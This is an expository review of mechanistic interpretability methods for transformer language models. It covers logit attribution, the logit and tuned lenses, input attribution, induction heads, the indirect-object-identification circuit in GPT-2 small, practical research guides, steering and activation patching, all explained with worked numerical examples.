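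They also looked for heads that copy. Placing W_OV between the embedding and unembedding matrices gives a table of how attending to each token changes the score of every token. The table has about 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so they used its eigenvalues to summarize it. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own scores. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads. However, they warn that a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the scores of some tokens it attends to.

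### Two layers and 169 paths

With two layers, the second layer's heads can read what the first layer's heads wrote. To see what this adds, take a model with 12 heads per layer and no feedforward blocks. Run it once on a text, record all the attention weights, and hold them fixed. Every head is now a linear function of its input. If H₁ and H₂ stand for the combined effect of the heads in each layer, and I for leaving the vectors unchanged, then

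logits = x(I + H₁)(I + H₂)W_U = xW_U + xH₁W_U + xH₂W_U + xH₁H₂W_U

The first term is the direct path from embedding to output. The next two contain 12 single-head paths each. The last contains 12 × 12 = 144 paths in which a second-layer head moves what a first-layer head has moved. The total is 169 paths, or 13², because a path can go through any of the 12 heads in a layer or skip the layer. With 12 layers there would be 13¹² paths, about 23 trillion.

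The longer paths may not matter much. Elhage and colleagues reran a two-layer model with its attention weights fixed, first cutting off every path through a head and then only those through two heads, and compared its errors. The single-head paths through the second layer mattered most. The two-head paths made little difference, though the researchers suspected they would matter more in larger models.

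Fixing the attention weights also hides one way that heads interact. A first-layer head can change *where* a second-layer head attends by altering the vectors that go into W_QK, but the 169 paths leave out this effect because they are computed with the attention weights already set. Feedforward blocks complicate the decomposition further, since they are nonlinear even when the attention weights are fixed, and they hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

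### Direct logit attribution, with a small example

Direct logit attribution uses one component's term in the sum to measure its contribution to a chosen token's logit. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so a contribution of, say, 2.7 means little by itself. Researchers therefore often compare a component's contributions to two tokens.

An invented model with a three-entry residual stream is completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The unembedding vector for "Mary" is (1, 0, 0) and the one for "John" is (0, 1, 0), so neither name's score depends on the third entry.

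| Component | Output at the last position | Mary | John | Mary − John |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0.1, 0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Early head | (0, 0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Late head | (2.7, 0.3, 0) | 2.7 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| Feedforward block | (0.5, 0.9, 0) | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| Total | (3.3, 1.3, 2) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 |

A difference of 2.0 makes "Mary" about 7.4 times as likely as "John". The late head seems responsible for all of it, the feedforward block slightly reduces it, and the early head seems irrelevant.

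But suppose the late head's attention depends on the third entry. With the early head's signal, it gives 90% of its weight to Mary and 10% to John. Without the signal, it gives each 50% and outputs (1.5, 1.5, 0). If the feedforward block's output stays the same, removing the early head changes the difference from 2.0 to −0.4, and the model now ranks "John" above "Mary". The early head's direct attribution is zero, but its total effect is 2.4. Direct logit attribution misses any effect that passes through a later component. Activation patching can detect such effects because the later layers run again after the change.

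The same arithmetic applies within each feedforward block and attention head. A block's output is a sum over its neurons, and a head's output is a sum over the positions it attends to, so a researcher can attribute part of a score to one neuron, or to one earlier word's contribution through one head.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Direct logit attribution treats each term of the sum separately, while the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, uses the running total. It multiplies the residual stream after a middle layer by W_U, as if the model had skipped the remaining layers. In the invented model, the names are tied at 0.1 until the late head runs. "Mary" then leads by 2.8 to 0.4, and by 3.3 to 1.3 after the feedforward block. The early head's signal never shows up because W_U gives the third entry no weight.

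This can show roughly where a prediction takes shape. However, Ferrando and colleagues report that the logit lens gives implausible predictions in some models. Nothing in training requires a middle layer to store information in the form that the output layer reads, since the later layers can convert it. The tuned lens, by Nora Belrose and co-authors, therefore adds a learned translation for each layer:

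logits at layer *l* = (xˡAₗ + bₗ)W_U

Here xˡ is the residual stream after layer *l*. Training adjusts Aₗ and bₗ so that the result matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. The logit lens is the special case in which Aₗ changes nothing and bₗ is zero.

The primer also notes that W_U can be thought of as a probe with one class for each vocabulary entry. The usual warning about probes therefore applies, especially to the tuned lens, which involves extra training. If the tuned lens decodes "Mary" at layer 6, the activation contains enough information to predict "Mary", but the model may not have used that information yet.

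### Input attribution and its failures

Input attribution, the older kind of localization, scores each input token by its influence on the prediction. Gradient methods estimate how much the output would change if the token's embedding changed slightly. Perturbation methods delete or alter the token and measure the change in the output. A third group tracks how attention mixes information between positions. Attention weights alone are a poor measure of influence, because a head can give a token a large weight while copying a very small vector from it.

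One improvement is to compare two possible next words. In "A report about the Impressionists has", many factors affect the probability of "has", including topic and style. Taking the gradient of the score for "has" minus the score for "have" removes much of the effect of factors that influence both words, and leaves mostly those that made the model choose the singular.

The primer lists many failures of popular attribution methods. The methods give conflicting results, and some results barely change when the model they are supposed to explain changes. The methods are also poor at revealing misleading correlations that the researcher did not already suspect. In realistic settings, two of the best known, SHAP and integrated gradients, are provably unreliable for predicting how a model would behave on a changed input. This is a serious problem because many people use attribution scores to make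 such predictions.

Gradients reveal little about why an attention head attends to a position when the head gives that position nearly all its weight. If the weight is *a*, the effect of a small change in the position's score is proportional to *a*(1 − *a*), which is 0.25 when *a* = 0.5 but only about 0.01 when *a* = 0.99. Elhage and colleagues point out that this could hide the token that led an induction head to the right position.

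Deleting tokens avoids that problem but creates two others. The shortened sentence may be unlike anything in the training data, so its output may be poor evidence of how the model handles the original. The primer also holds that a token has no influence if deleting it changes nothing, which is too strong. If two words carry the same information, deleting either one may have no effect even though the model relies on both.

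### The catalogue of discovered behaviours

The last major part of the primer lists what researchers had found inside transformers with these methods by May 2024. The table gives a selection.

| Part of the model | Reported behaviour | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Subword-joiner heads | Attend to earlier fragments of the current word | Attention patterns |
| Syntactic heads | Attend to a word in a particular grammatical relation, such as the object | Attention patterns, compared with a random baseline |
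| Successor heads | Raise the score of the next item in a series, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday" | Weights |
| Attention sinks | Heads put most of their weight on the first token when they have little to add | Small vectors at the attended token |
| Early-layer neurons | Respond to particular short sequences of tokens | Activations |
| Language-specific neurons | Affect which language the model writes in | Interventions on the neurons |
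| Universal neurons | 1–5% of neurons respond to the same inputs in GPT-2 models trained from different random starts | Correlations between activations |
| Greater-than circuit | After "from the year 1814 to the year 18", raises the scores of later years | Patching |

The catalogue's last column matters because an attention pattern shows only where a head gets its information, and the head may do something unexpected with it. Automatic descriptions of neurons have a similar problem. One project had GPT-4 describe what made neurons in GPT-2 XL respond, but a later study found that those neurons had no causal influence on the concepts described.

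The catalogue also includes results that undermine its labels. Sparse autoencoders trained on attention outputs revealed features unrelated to induction in the outputs of induction heads. A study of the ten strongest features of every head in GPT-2 small concluded that only about 10% of heads had a single role. A name such as "successor head" therefore describes what a head does on some inputs, and the same head may do other things on other inputs.

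### Induction heads

The background section described how two heads together continue a repeated sequence, A B … A, with B. The QK matrix shows how they connect. If e_A and e_B are the embeddings of the tokens and W_OV belongs to the first head, called a previous-token head, the vector at B becomes e_B + e_A W_OV. When the induction head later runs at the second A, its matching score for B's position is

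e_A W_QK (e_B + e_A W_OV)ᵀ = e_A W_QK e_Bᵀ + e_A W_QK W_OVᵀ e_Aᵀ

The last term has the same token at both ends. If the matrices between them give high scores to identical tokens, the induction head attends to B, the token that followed A last time. Its own OV matrix then copies B to the output. This method needs at least two attention layers because the first head has to finish before the second can find a match.

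Elhage and colleagues found these heads in a two-layer model without feedforward blocks. On the opening of the first *Harry Potter* book, the heads helped complete names that had already appeared, such as "Dursley" and "Potters", which the tokenizer splits into fragments. The researchers then tried a harder test, a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Ordinary word statistics don't help predict such a sequence, but the heads still attended to the token that had followed the current token's earlier occurrence.

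They also checked the weights. If the theory is right, an induction head's OV matrix should copy tokens and its combined QK term should match identical ones, so both should have mostly positive eigenvalues. This was true of all the induction heads. They considered whether the test was circular, since they had first noticed these heads because of their strong connection to a previous-token head. But a strong connection could still have had negative eigenvalues, so the result is evidence for the theory.

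In the original account, a software bug made the connections between heads look simpler than they were. Chris Olah described the corrected analysis in a later note. The basic mechanism still holds, but two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

Ferrando and colleagues describe how later work extended the research on induction heads. These heads appear widely in language models, and some match meaning as well as exact tokens, for instance by continuing a pattern when the earlier words were in another language. Versions that match several tokens at once seem important for in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt.

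### The indirect object identification circuit

The primer's main example of many components working together comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*, by Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022). They studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. A model can do this by finding the names, discarding the one that appears twice, and outputting the other. They argued that 26 attention heads in seven classes carry out something close to this procedure.

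| Class of heads | Where they act | What they attend to | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | The word after the first "John" | The first "John" | Copy information about "John" one position forward |
| Duplicate token | The second "John" | The first "John" | Signal that the name is repeated, and where |
| Induction | The second "John" | The word after the first "John" | Provide the same signal by another route |
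| S-inhibition | The final "to" | The second "John" | Turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | The final "to" | "Mary" | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | The final "to" | "Mary" | Lower the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | The final "to" | Varies | Copy names when the name movers are missing |

The researchers generated sentences from 15 templates. Across 100,000 of them, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. The researchers then used path patching to find the circuit, working backwards from the model's output. They replaced each head's output with the one it produced on a matching sentence containing three unrelated names, but only along a chosen route, and measured how much the logit difference fell.

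Three heads in layers 9 and 10 had a large positive direct effect and gave "Mary" an average of 59% of their attention. To test whether these heads copy names in general, the researchers fed other names through the heads' OV matrices. The same name was among the top five output tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Four S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 direct these name movers to "Mary". Wang and colleagues found them by patching the routes into the name movers' queries. They are a real case of the early head in the invented example above. These heads pass on two signals, the identity of the repeated name and the position of its first occurrence. The position signal has the larger effect and comes from the duplicate token and induction heads. Altering only the position information in those heads' outputs reduced the logit difference by at least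 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Altering the name while keeping the position had less than 8% of that effect. So the induction heads mainly signal position here, although they are best known for copying. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the induction heads produce the position signal.

Most surprisingly, when the researchers removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They added the eight strongest of these heads to the circuit as backup name movers. They guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, which encourages redundancy.

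The primer helps explain another part of this result. Wang and colleagues had speculated that the two negative name movers hedge against confident mistakes. Later work identified such heads as copy suppression heads, which lower the score of a word that appears in the context when the model is already predicting it strongly. In "All's fair in love and", for example, they help prevent a second "love". Without the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the suppression weakens, which makes up for some of the loss without any head taking over.

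The redundancy also makes the circuit hard to verify. To test faithfulness, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average, and the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. But a smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, came even closer to the full model, with a gap of 0.1 compared with 0.46 for the larger circuit. On faithfulness alone, the smaller circuit would therefore score better, even though it leaves out ten heads with known effects.

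Their stricter completeness test removes the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and checks that the two still behave alike. The full circuit did well when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads, but the smaller circuit did badly. When they searched for the most damaging sets, the gap between the full circuit and the model reached 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference, and the smaller circuit's gap was similar. GPT-2 small evidently has ways to do the task that the 26 heads do not capture.

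The account also leaves out the feedforward blocks, which kept running normally throughout. Removing any one of them except the first barely affected the model's performance on the task, but removing all of those after the first left the model unable to do it.

Still, the circuit led to a correct prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. The researchers inserted "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, and the share of sentences in which the model ranked "John" above "Mary" rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the share was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the rise. They concede that someone could have found such examples without the circuit.

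The 99.3% figure counts a success whenever "Mary" scores higher than "John", even if the model's top prediction is another word. The correct name gets an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for GPT-2 small on the same task, probably because it uses a stricter measure.

Wang and colleagues also could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John". Ferrando and co-authors acknowledge that, more generally, researchers could often describe where an attention head attends without knowing which features make it attend there. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since introduced a method that explains attention patterns through interactions between features.

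The circuit is now so well known that an AI agent that reports finding it may only be recalling it, which makes it a doubtful test for AI systems that do interpretability research. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the name movers, S-inhibition heads and induction heads and lists individual heads from published work, but wrongly credits the discovery to Anthropic.

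## Two practical guides for researchers (2024 and 2026)

*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) is for readers, such as new doctoral students, who have read about induction heads and the Mary and John circuit but may not know how to start their own study. It sorts research by question into feature studies (what information an activation contains), circuit studies (how a model produces a behaviour) and universality studies (whether a finding holds for other models and tasks). The 2026 guide by Zhang and colleagues is for people who want to change a model, so it separates methods for finding a part of the model from methods for altering it.

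### The beginner's roadmap

Rai and colleagues give each kind of study a sequence of steps and a choice of techniques.

| Study | Question | Steps | Usual techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted feature study | Does this activation encode feature F? | Propose a feature; test for it | Probes, Patchscopes, logit lens |
| Open-ended feature study | What features does this activation encode? | Observe; explain | Sparse autoencoders, logit lens, displays of the text that activates a neuron |
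| Circuit study of a behaviour | Which parts produce it, and how? | Choose a behaviour and dataset; define the graph; find the important parts; explain each one | Activation patching, ablation |
| Circuit study of one component | What does this part do? | Explain it | Attention patterns, logit lens, ablation |
| Universality study | Does the finding recur elsewhere? | Choose features or circuits; choose other models or other tasks; repeat the study | As above |

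A researcher who suspects that an activation encodes whether the input is Python code can easily check with a probe, but the probe must be trained on labelled examples. Patchscopes, a method by Ghandeharioun and co-authors, needs no training. The researcher copies the activation into a second prompt designed to make the model put it into words. For example, they might take the activation at the end of "Amazon's former CEO" and insert it at the question mark in "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?". If the model continues with "Jeff Bezos", Rai and colleagues infer that the activation contains the name. That inference is a little too strong for activations from early layers, because the remaining layers still run and could compute the name. It is also hard to write a prompt that draws out something abstract, such as a grammatical role.

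An open-ended study suits a researcher who has no particular feature in mind. The logit lens is a poor tool for this because it mostly reveals what the model is about to predict. While completing "English translation for nourriture is", a model may represent the fact that the word is French, but the logit lens will probably show only predictions such as "food". Sparse autoencoders can find such features, but a person or another language model has to label them. In a 2022 study, Elhage and co-authors told labellers to call a neuron interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

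A label can pass this test and still be wrong. Rai and colleagues describe feature absorption, in which a latent activates on every word that starts with "E" except, say, "Elephant". Its strongest activations all fit the rule "starts with E", so a labeller who looks only at those will miss the exception.

In a circuit study, the second step limits how detailed the explanation can be. For subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a small open model, researchers used SAE latents as nodes and found a circuit of fewer than 100. For arithmetic in Llama 3 8B, they used attention heads and whole feedforward blocks as nodes. The addition circuit had six heads and the multiplication circuit had 20, and both included every feedforward block. These circuits narrow down the heads considerably but show little about how the feedforward blocks multiply.

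To explain a component, a researcher forms a hypothesis and tests it. For example, they might guess that a head is a copy suppression head, like those in GPT-2 small, and remove it to see whether the suppression disappears. If nothing changes, they need a new hypothesis. The finished circuit should be faithful and complete, as Wang and colleagues used those terms for the Mary and John circuit, and minimal, meaning that removing any part of it makes a difference. Rai and colleagues add that circuits have generalized poorly to adversarial examples, so it makes sense to test them on inputs unlike those used to find them.

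The choice of unit also affects universality studies. The universal neurons in Ferrando and colleagues' catalogue were only a small share of GPT-2's neurons, while later studies found that SAE latents were highly similar even between models of different sizes and designs. Rai and colleagues suggest that polysemantic neurons may hide features that the models share. But they also report a concern that SAE latents may reflect patterns in the autoencoder's training text, in which case some of the similarity could come from that text.

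### From the first version to a conference tutorial

The roadmap was much shorter in the July 2024 version, with one diagram, a few paragraphs of explanation, and no workflow for universality. Rai and colleagues organized that version by technique and discussed evaluation separately. In later revisions they made the research questions the main structure, added worked case studies, and listed each technique's advantages and limitations where a reader has to choose one.

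The advice on evaluating features also changed between the two guides. The 2024 guide suggested measuring a feature's faithfulness by asking people how confident they were in its interpretation. The 2026 guide separates whether the feature exists in the model from whether people can understand its description. This is an improvement, because a clear description can be wrong and a real feature can be hard to describe. However, researchers still rely on indirect measures, such as a probe's accuracy or an autoencoder's reconstruction error, to judge whether a feature exists.

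The revision also treats the linear representation hypothesis more cautiously. The first version introduced it with the "king" and "queen" example from word embeddings and mentioned no evidence against it. The revision adds the circular representation of weekdays and a result from Csordás and co-authors, who found recurrent networks that distinguish the items in a sequence by the magnitude of a vector instead of its direction.

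Yao and Rai (2025) turned the survey into the *ICML 2025 Tutorial on Mechanistic Interpretability for Language Models*, a session scheduled for 14 July 2025 at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They followed the survey's outline and taught from the roadmap.

### Locate: finding the part to change

Zhang and colleagues say that some earlier reviews, including the one by Rai and co-authors, discuss applications but describe methods too generally for a reader with a specific problem. They also criticize earlier reviews for blurring the difference between diagnosing a model and intervening in it. Their own guide has three stages: locating the part of the model responsible for a behaviour, steering the model by altering that part, and using the change to improve the model.

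The parts a researcher can locate are token embeddings, the residual stream, attention heads, feedforward blocks, individual neurons and SAE latents. For each method, the guide gives a formula and lists which of these parts it applies to. SAE latents differ from the other parts because they belong to a separate network that only approximates the model's activations. This network is also large: according to Zhang and colleagues, its dictionary typically has 16 to 128 times as many entries as the residual stream has dimensions. For a model with 32 layers and a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, about the shape of an 8-billion-parameter Llama, even the smallest of these dictionaries needs about 540 million weights, so one for every layer would need about 17 billion, twice as many as the model itself.

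The guide lists six families of locating methods. Three of them, which Rai and colleagues also cover, are probing, vocabulary projection (the logit lens and similar methods) and circuit discovery. The other three score a part's importance in different ways.

Magnitude analysis ranks parts of a model by how large their values are. Galichin and co-authors used it to look for SAE latents involved in reasoning by scoring how often and how strongly each latent was active around words such as "Wait" and "Therefore". The method takes little compute because it only requires running the model normally. However, a later layer may cancel a large activation, and a latent that merely detects the word "Wait" could score well. Zhang and colleagues recommend the method only for a first pass.

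Causal attribution includes activation patching and ablation. If *o* is a part's activation, *õ* is its replacement and *F* is some output, such as the score of a particular token, the effect is

ΔF = F(with *o* replaced by *õ*) − F(with *o* left alone)

This is much better evidence, but each part needs its own run of the model. GPT-2 small has 156 heads and feedforward blocks, which is manageable, but it also has 36,864 neurons. Gradient detection estimates all the effects at once. One forward pass and one backward pass give the gradient of *F* with respect to every activation, and then

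ΔF ≈ (gradient of F at *o*) · (*õ* − *o*)

The estimate is good for small changes, but removing a part entirely is often a large change. Suppose *F* equals *o* until *o* reaches 1 and stays at 1 after that, and *o* is currently 2. Removing *o* lowers *F* from 1 to 0, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so the estimated effect is also zero. Integrated gradients, a variant that averages the gradient between 0 and 2, gives the correct answer here because the average is 0.5 and 0.5 × 2 = 1. It needs many gradient calculations instead of one, though. The guide recommends using gradients to narrow down the candidates and then intervening to confirm the best ones.

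### Steer: three ways to intervene

Steering usually means adding a vector to a model's activations while it runs. Zhang and colleagues use the word more broadly, for three kinds of change:

| Type | Change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Amplitude manipulation | Multiply an activation by a chosen number, or set it to zero | Switch off neurons associated with a writing style |
| Vector arithmetic | x ← x + αv | Add a "mine" direction to the activations of an Othello model |
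| Targeted optimization | Adjust only selected weights | Rewrite one fact in the feedforward blocks that appear to store it |

A change to activations lasts only while someone applies it, but a change to the weights remains until someone reverses it. Some of these operations also appear in the locating stage. For example, a researcher might set a neuron to zero to see what it does, which is locating, and then leave it at zero because the output is better, which is steering. Zhang and colleagues' distinction between diagnosis and intervention is therefore mostly about purpose.

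Vector arithmetic requires a direction *v* and a strength α. The direction can come from a probe, as it did for Othello, or from an autoencoder's dictionary. Templeton and co-authors changed what a model wrote by adjusting the activations of autoencoder latents related to unsafe code and gender bias.

The invented Mary and John model from the discussion of direct logit attribution shows why the steering strength α is hard to choose. "Mary" leads "John" by 2.0 at the output. Adding α times (−1, 1, 0) to the last residual stream vector lowers Mary's score by α and raises John's by α, so the lead becomes 2 − 2α. The names tie at α = 1, and "John" leads by 1 at α = 1.5. But adding the same vector on every prompt at α = 1.5 will reverse every case in which "Mary" led by less than 3, including those where "Mary" was the right answer. Real steering is less predictable because researchers often add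 the vector at a middle layer, and the later layers then process it.

Successful steering shows that a direction can change the output, but it is weaker evidence about what the model normally does with it. Rai and colleagues similarly note that although Templeton and co-authors showed that the safety-related latents influence the output, nobody had identified the circuits that use them.

### Improve: what the changes are for

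Zhang and colleagues group applications under alignment, capability and efficiency, and divide these into eight scenarios, including bias, multilingual ability, reasoning and cheaper training. One example, Shi and co-authors' work on conflicts between a model's stored knowledge and its prompt, follows the three stages in order. They used integrated gradients to score how much each neuron contributes to processing the context, selected the neurons that scored highest across examples, and reweighted them so that the model relied more on the prompt.

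Comparing the residual stream before and after a layer is a simple way to look for efficiency gains. If the two are nearly the same, the layer may be redundant, and an engineer can try removing it. Geva and co-authors used a related idea to stop the model's computation early, once its prediction seemed settled.

Rai and colleagues are sceptical of the field's record on improving models. They write that most studies include applications only as an extra check on toy tasks, without rigorous comparisons with other methods. Such comparisons matter because a steered model may beat the original and still do worse than the original would with a better prompt. In their first version, Rai and colleagues named one exception, by Marks and co-authors, who used SAE latents to find out which cues a classifier relied on. The researchers removed the cues that people judged irrelevant to the task, and the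 classifier then generalized better than it did with several baseline methods.

Zhang and colleagues justify the approach partly by arguing that progress from larger models and more data is running into bottlenecks. Their case does not really depend on this, because a way to correct a model precisely and with little compute would be useful even if larger models kept improving.

### One wrong answer, two procedures

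Both guides use the Space Needle's location in Seattle as an example of a fact that a model stores. A model might complete "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Portland" instead of "Seattle".

Rai and colleagues advise choosing a behaviour that the model performs well, so a circuit study should start with landmarks that the model places correctly rather than with this prompt. Geva and co-authors described three steps in such cases. Feedforward blocks add related facts to the activation at the landmark's name, attention heads carry the relation ("is in the city of") to the final position, and later attention heads extract the answer.

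The researcher can then check which step fails for the Space Needle. Patchscopes might show whether the activation at "Needle" contains "Seattle". So might the attribute lens of Hernandez and co-authors, which learns a linear map from a subject's activation to the answer for one relation, here "is located in". If either method finds "Seattle", the model probably has the fact and fails to extract it. If neither does, the fact may be missing, although both methods can fail to detect information in an unexpected form.

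Someone following Zhang and colleagues would start with the wrong answer, "Portland". They could look for its source with causal tracing, a method by Meng and co-authors that is normally used on correct answers but works just as well on wrong ones. Say the model gives "Portland" a probability of 0.60. The researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", and the probability falls to 0.10. They then restore the original activations one at a time. If restoring one feedforward block's output at "Needle" brings the probability back to 0.45, that output alone recovers 0.35 of the lost 0.50, or 70%. The researcher would then adjust that block's weights until the model answered "Seattle". Meng and co-authors used this kind of edit to change a correct answer to a wrong one, replacing "Seattle" with "Paris".

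If the prompt included a travel guide that mentioned Seattle, the method of Shi and co-authors would be a better choice, because the right answer would already be in the prompt and the model would only need to give it more weight.

The second procedure produces a fix sooner, but it can fix the wrong thing. Chughtai and co-authors found that models recall facts through several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up. If three of them each add 1 to Portland's lead over Seattle, reversing one still leaves "Portland" ahead by 1. An editor could change that one mechanism more strongly until the answer changed, but the other two would still contribute to "Portland", and the model might give that answer again if the question were reworded. The editor should therefore at least try other wordings, and check that the model does not now answer "Seattle" for other landmarks, such as the Eiffel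 Tower.

Diagnosis matters even more for questions that need two facts, such as which river runs through the city where a landmark stands. Biran and co-authors found that early layers handle the first fact well, but the model often gets to the second too late, when the remaining layers may no longer be able to look it up. The weights could store both facts correctly, in which case editing either one would not fix the problem.

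However, Rai and colleagues' procedure may produce a convincing explanation of the error without fixing it, so that the model still outputs "Portland". That is a lot of work for little benefit if a developer has only one wrong fact to correct. The procedure makes more sense when the same kind of error keeps recurring.

### Research aimed only at understanding

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that many researchers study models to make scientific discoveries, but they deliberately focus on practical uses. Their guide has no section on universality or on how mechanisms form during training. For example, Singh and co-authors measured how strongly heads behave like induction heads in order to track how they develop. Zhang and colleagues cite this work as an example of ranking heads by their attention, but explain little about the heads' development.

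Rai and colleagues give such research more space. They discuss how later fine-tuning affects existing mechanisms and how abilities can change suddenly during training, sometimes at the same time as induction circuits form. But their roadmap has no workflow for studying a model as it trains.

Researchers disagree about how much of the field's effort should go into each kind of work. *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, describes a 2026 event planned partly to encourage debate between "pragmatic and ambitious approaches". The two are sometimes hard to separate. Rai and colleagues describe a 2024 study of direct preference optimization, which trains a model on people's choices between answers and can make its output less toxic. The study found that the training left the model's ability to produce toxic text in place and taught the model to bypass the parts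 responsible, so someone could reactivate them. This finding doesn't improve a model by itself, so it has no obvious place in a guide organized around improvements, but it would be useful to a developer who relies on that training to make a model safe.

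## Mueller and co-authors' survey of causal methods (August 2024)

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a language model that refuses a request. The model may have represented the request as toxic, or it may have reacted only to the mention of a demographic group. A model that relies on toxicity is much more likely to handle new requests sensibly, so it matters which internal variable connects the request to the refusal. Mueller and colleagues call such a variable, or the part of the network that holds it, a mediator.

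Mueller and colleagues group studies by the kind of mediator (the part of the model being studied) and then by how researchers search for it, whereas earlier reviews grouped studies by method. Mueller and colleagues chose this grouping because different methods share the same problems when applied to the same kind of mediator. For example, any study of single neurons has to deal with polysemantic ones.

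| Mediator | Usual search | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layers, attention blocks or feedforward blocks | Test each one; train probes | There are few of them | Each holds many kinds of information |
| Neurons and attention heads | Test each one | They are easy to list and already part of the model | Most have several roles |
| Directions | Train probes or sparse autoencoders | They are often easier to interpret | There are infinitely many, and the model may not use the one that training finds |
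| Subspaces of several dimensions | Train against a hypothesis about the model's algorithm | They can capture a variable spread over many neurons | The researcher needs a hypothesis and carefully matched prompts |

Testing the attention heads of GPT-2 small one at a time takes 144 runs, but testing every combination would take 2¹⁴⁴ runs, which is more than 10⁴³.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

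The survey's basic measure comes from causal mediation analysis, a framework by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In 2020, Jesse Vig and co-authors popularized it for language models by measuring how much neurons and attention heads contributed to gender bias.

Suppose the input changes from x to x′. Let z(x) be the value that the mediator naturally takes on input x, and let m(x, z) be the measured output when the input is x and the mediator has the value z. Then

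total effect = m(x′, z(x′)) − m(x, z(x))

direct effect = m(x′, z(x)) − m(x, z(x))

indirect effect = m(x, z(x′)) − m(x, z(x))

The total effect is simply how much the output changes when the input changes, so it says nothing about any particular part. For the direct effect, the researcher changes the input but holds the mediator at its old value, which leaves only the influence that bypasses the mediator. For the indirect effect, they keep the old input and give the mediator the value it would have had with the new one. (Signs vary. Even within the survey, the equation for the indirect effect subtracts in the opposite order from the diagram.)

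Suppose an input x changes from 0 to 1 and a mediator z copies x. If the output is 2x + 3z, the total effect is 5, the direct effect is 2 and the indirect effect is 3. If the output is x times z, the total effect is 1, but the direct and indirect effects are both 0 because changing x or z alone leaves the output at 0. Networks contain many such interactions, so indirect effects are not shares of a total.

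The choice of mediator can also make the measurement useless. Everything the model computes from the prompt passes through the residual stream. If a researcher replaces the whole stream after some layer, at every position, with its values from another prompt, the model gives exactly the output it would have given for that prompt. The indirect effect then equals the total effect at every layer, so it can't be used to locate the computation.

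### Activation patching with two landmarks

Activation patching measures an indirect effect by experiment. Suppose a researcher wants to find where a model processes a landmark's location. The clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in", which the model completes with "Rome". The corrupted prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris". The output measure is the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris". With invented numbers, the procedure is:

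1. Run the clean prompt and save the activations. The logit difference is 4.
2. Run the corrupted prompt. The logit difference is −2.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation with its saved clean value, such as a feedforward block's output at the last token of the landmark's name. The later layers run as usual, and the logit difference is 2.5.
4. Compute the share of the gap that the patch recovered:

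   recovery = (2.5 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 4.5 / 6 = 0.75

5. Repeat with other blocks, layers and positions.

Here the total effect is 6 and the indirect effect is 4.5, so the recovery is 0.75. The block may only pass on what an earlier block computed. Both blocks then get high scores, which can add up to more than 1, so a recovery of 0.75 does not mean that the block does three quarters of the computation.

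The choice of prompts limits what the experiment can find. Both prompts are English sentences about a location, so patching will miss the parts of the model that handle those shared properties. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) suggest other pairs for other questions. Patching from the Italian prompt "Il Colosseo è dentro" would show where the model represents the language, and comparing "in the city of" with "in the country of" would show where it selects which fact to recall.

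Mueller and colleagues describe such targeted patches as precise but likely to miss relevant parts. Setting activations to zero can instead pick out parts that aren't relevant. If a researcher removes a neuron that detects the word "dog", the model's preference for "is" over "are" may fall in sentences about a dog, although the neuron has little to do with how the model handles grammar in general. Zeros can also put the model in a state that no real text would produce. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports that Lawrence Chan and co-authors made the same objection to using average values, and preferred activations from other real inputs.

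Heimersheim and Nanda recommend the logit difference over probabilities because increasing a logit by 2 can raise a probability by 1 or by 40 percentage points, depending on the starting probability. But the logit difference can also mislead. If a patch damages the model so that it gives both cities the same logit, the difference rises from −2 to 0. This counts as a recovery of 0.33, even though the patch supplied no information about Rome. They therefore advise checking each answer's score separately.

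One pair of prompts is weak evidence in any case. *PatchLens* (2026), which teaches the method to non-experts with these same two landmarks, notes that researchers normally test many pairs. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats measured effects as estimates from a sample and recommends rechecking them with resampled data and reworded prompts.

### Necessary and sufficient parts

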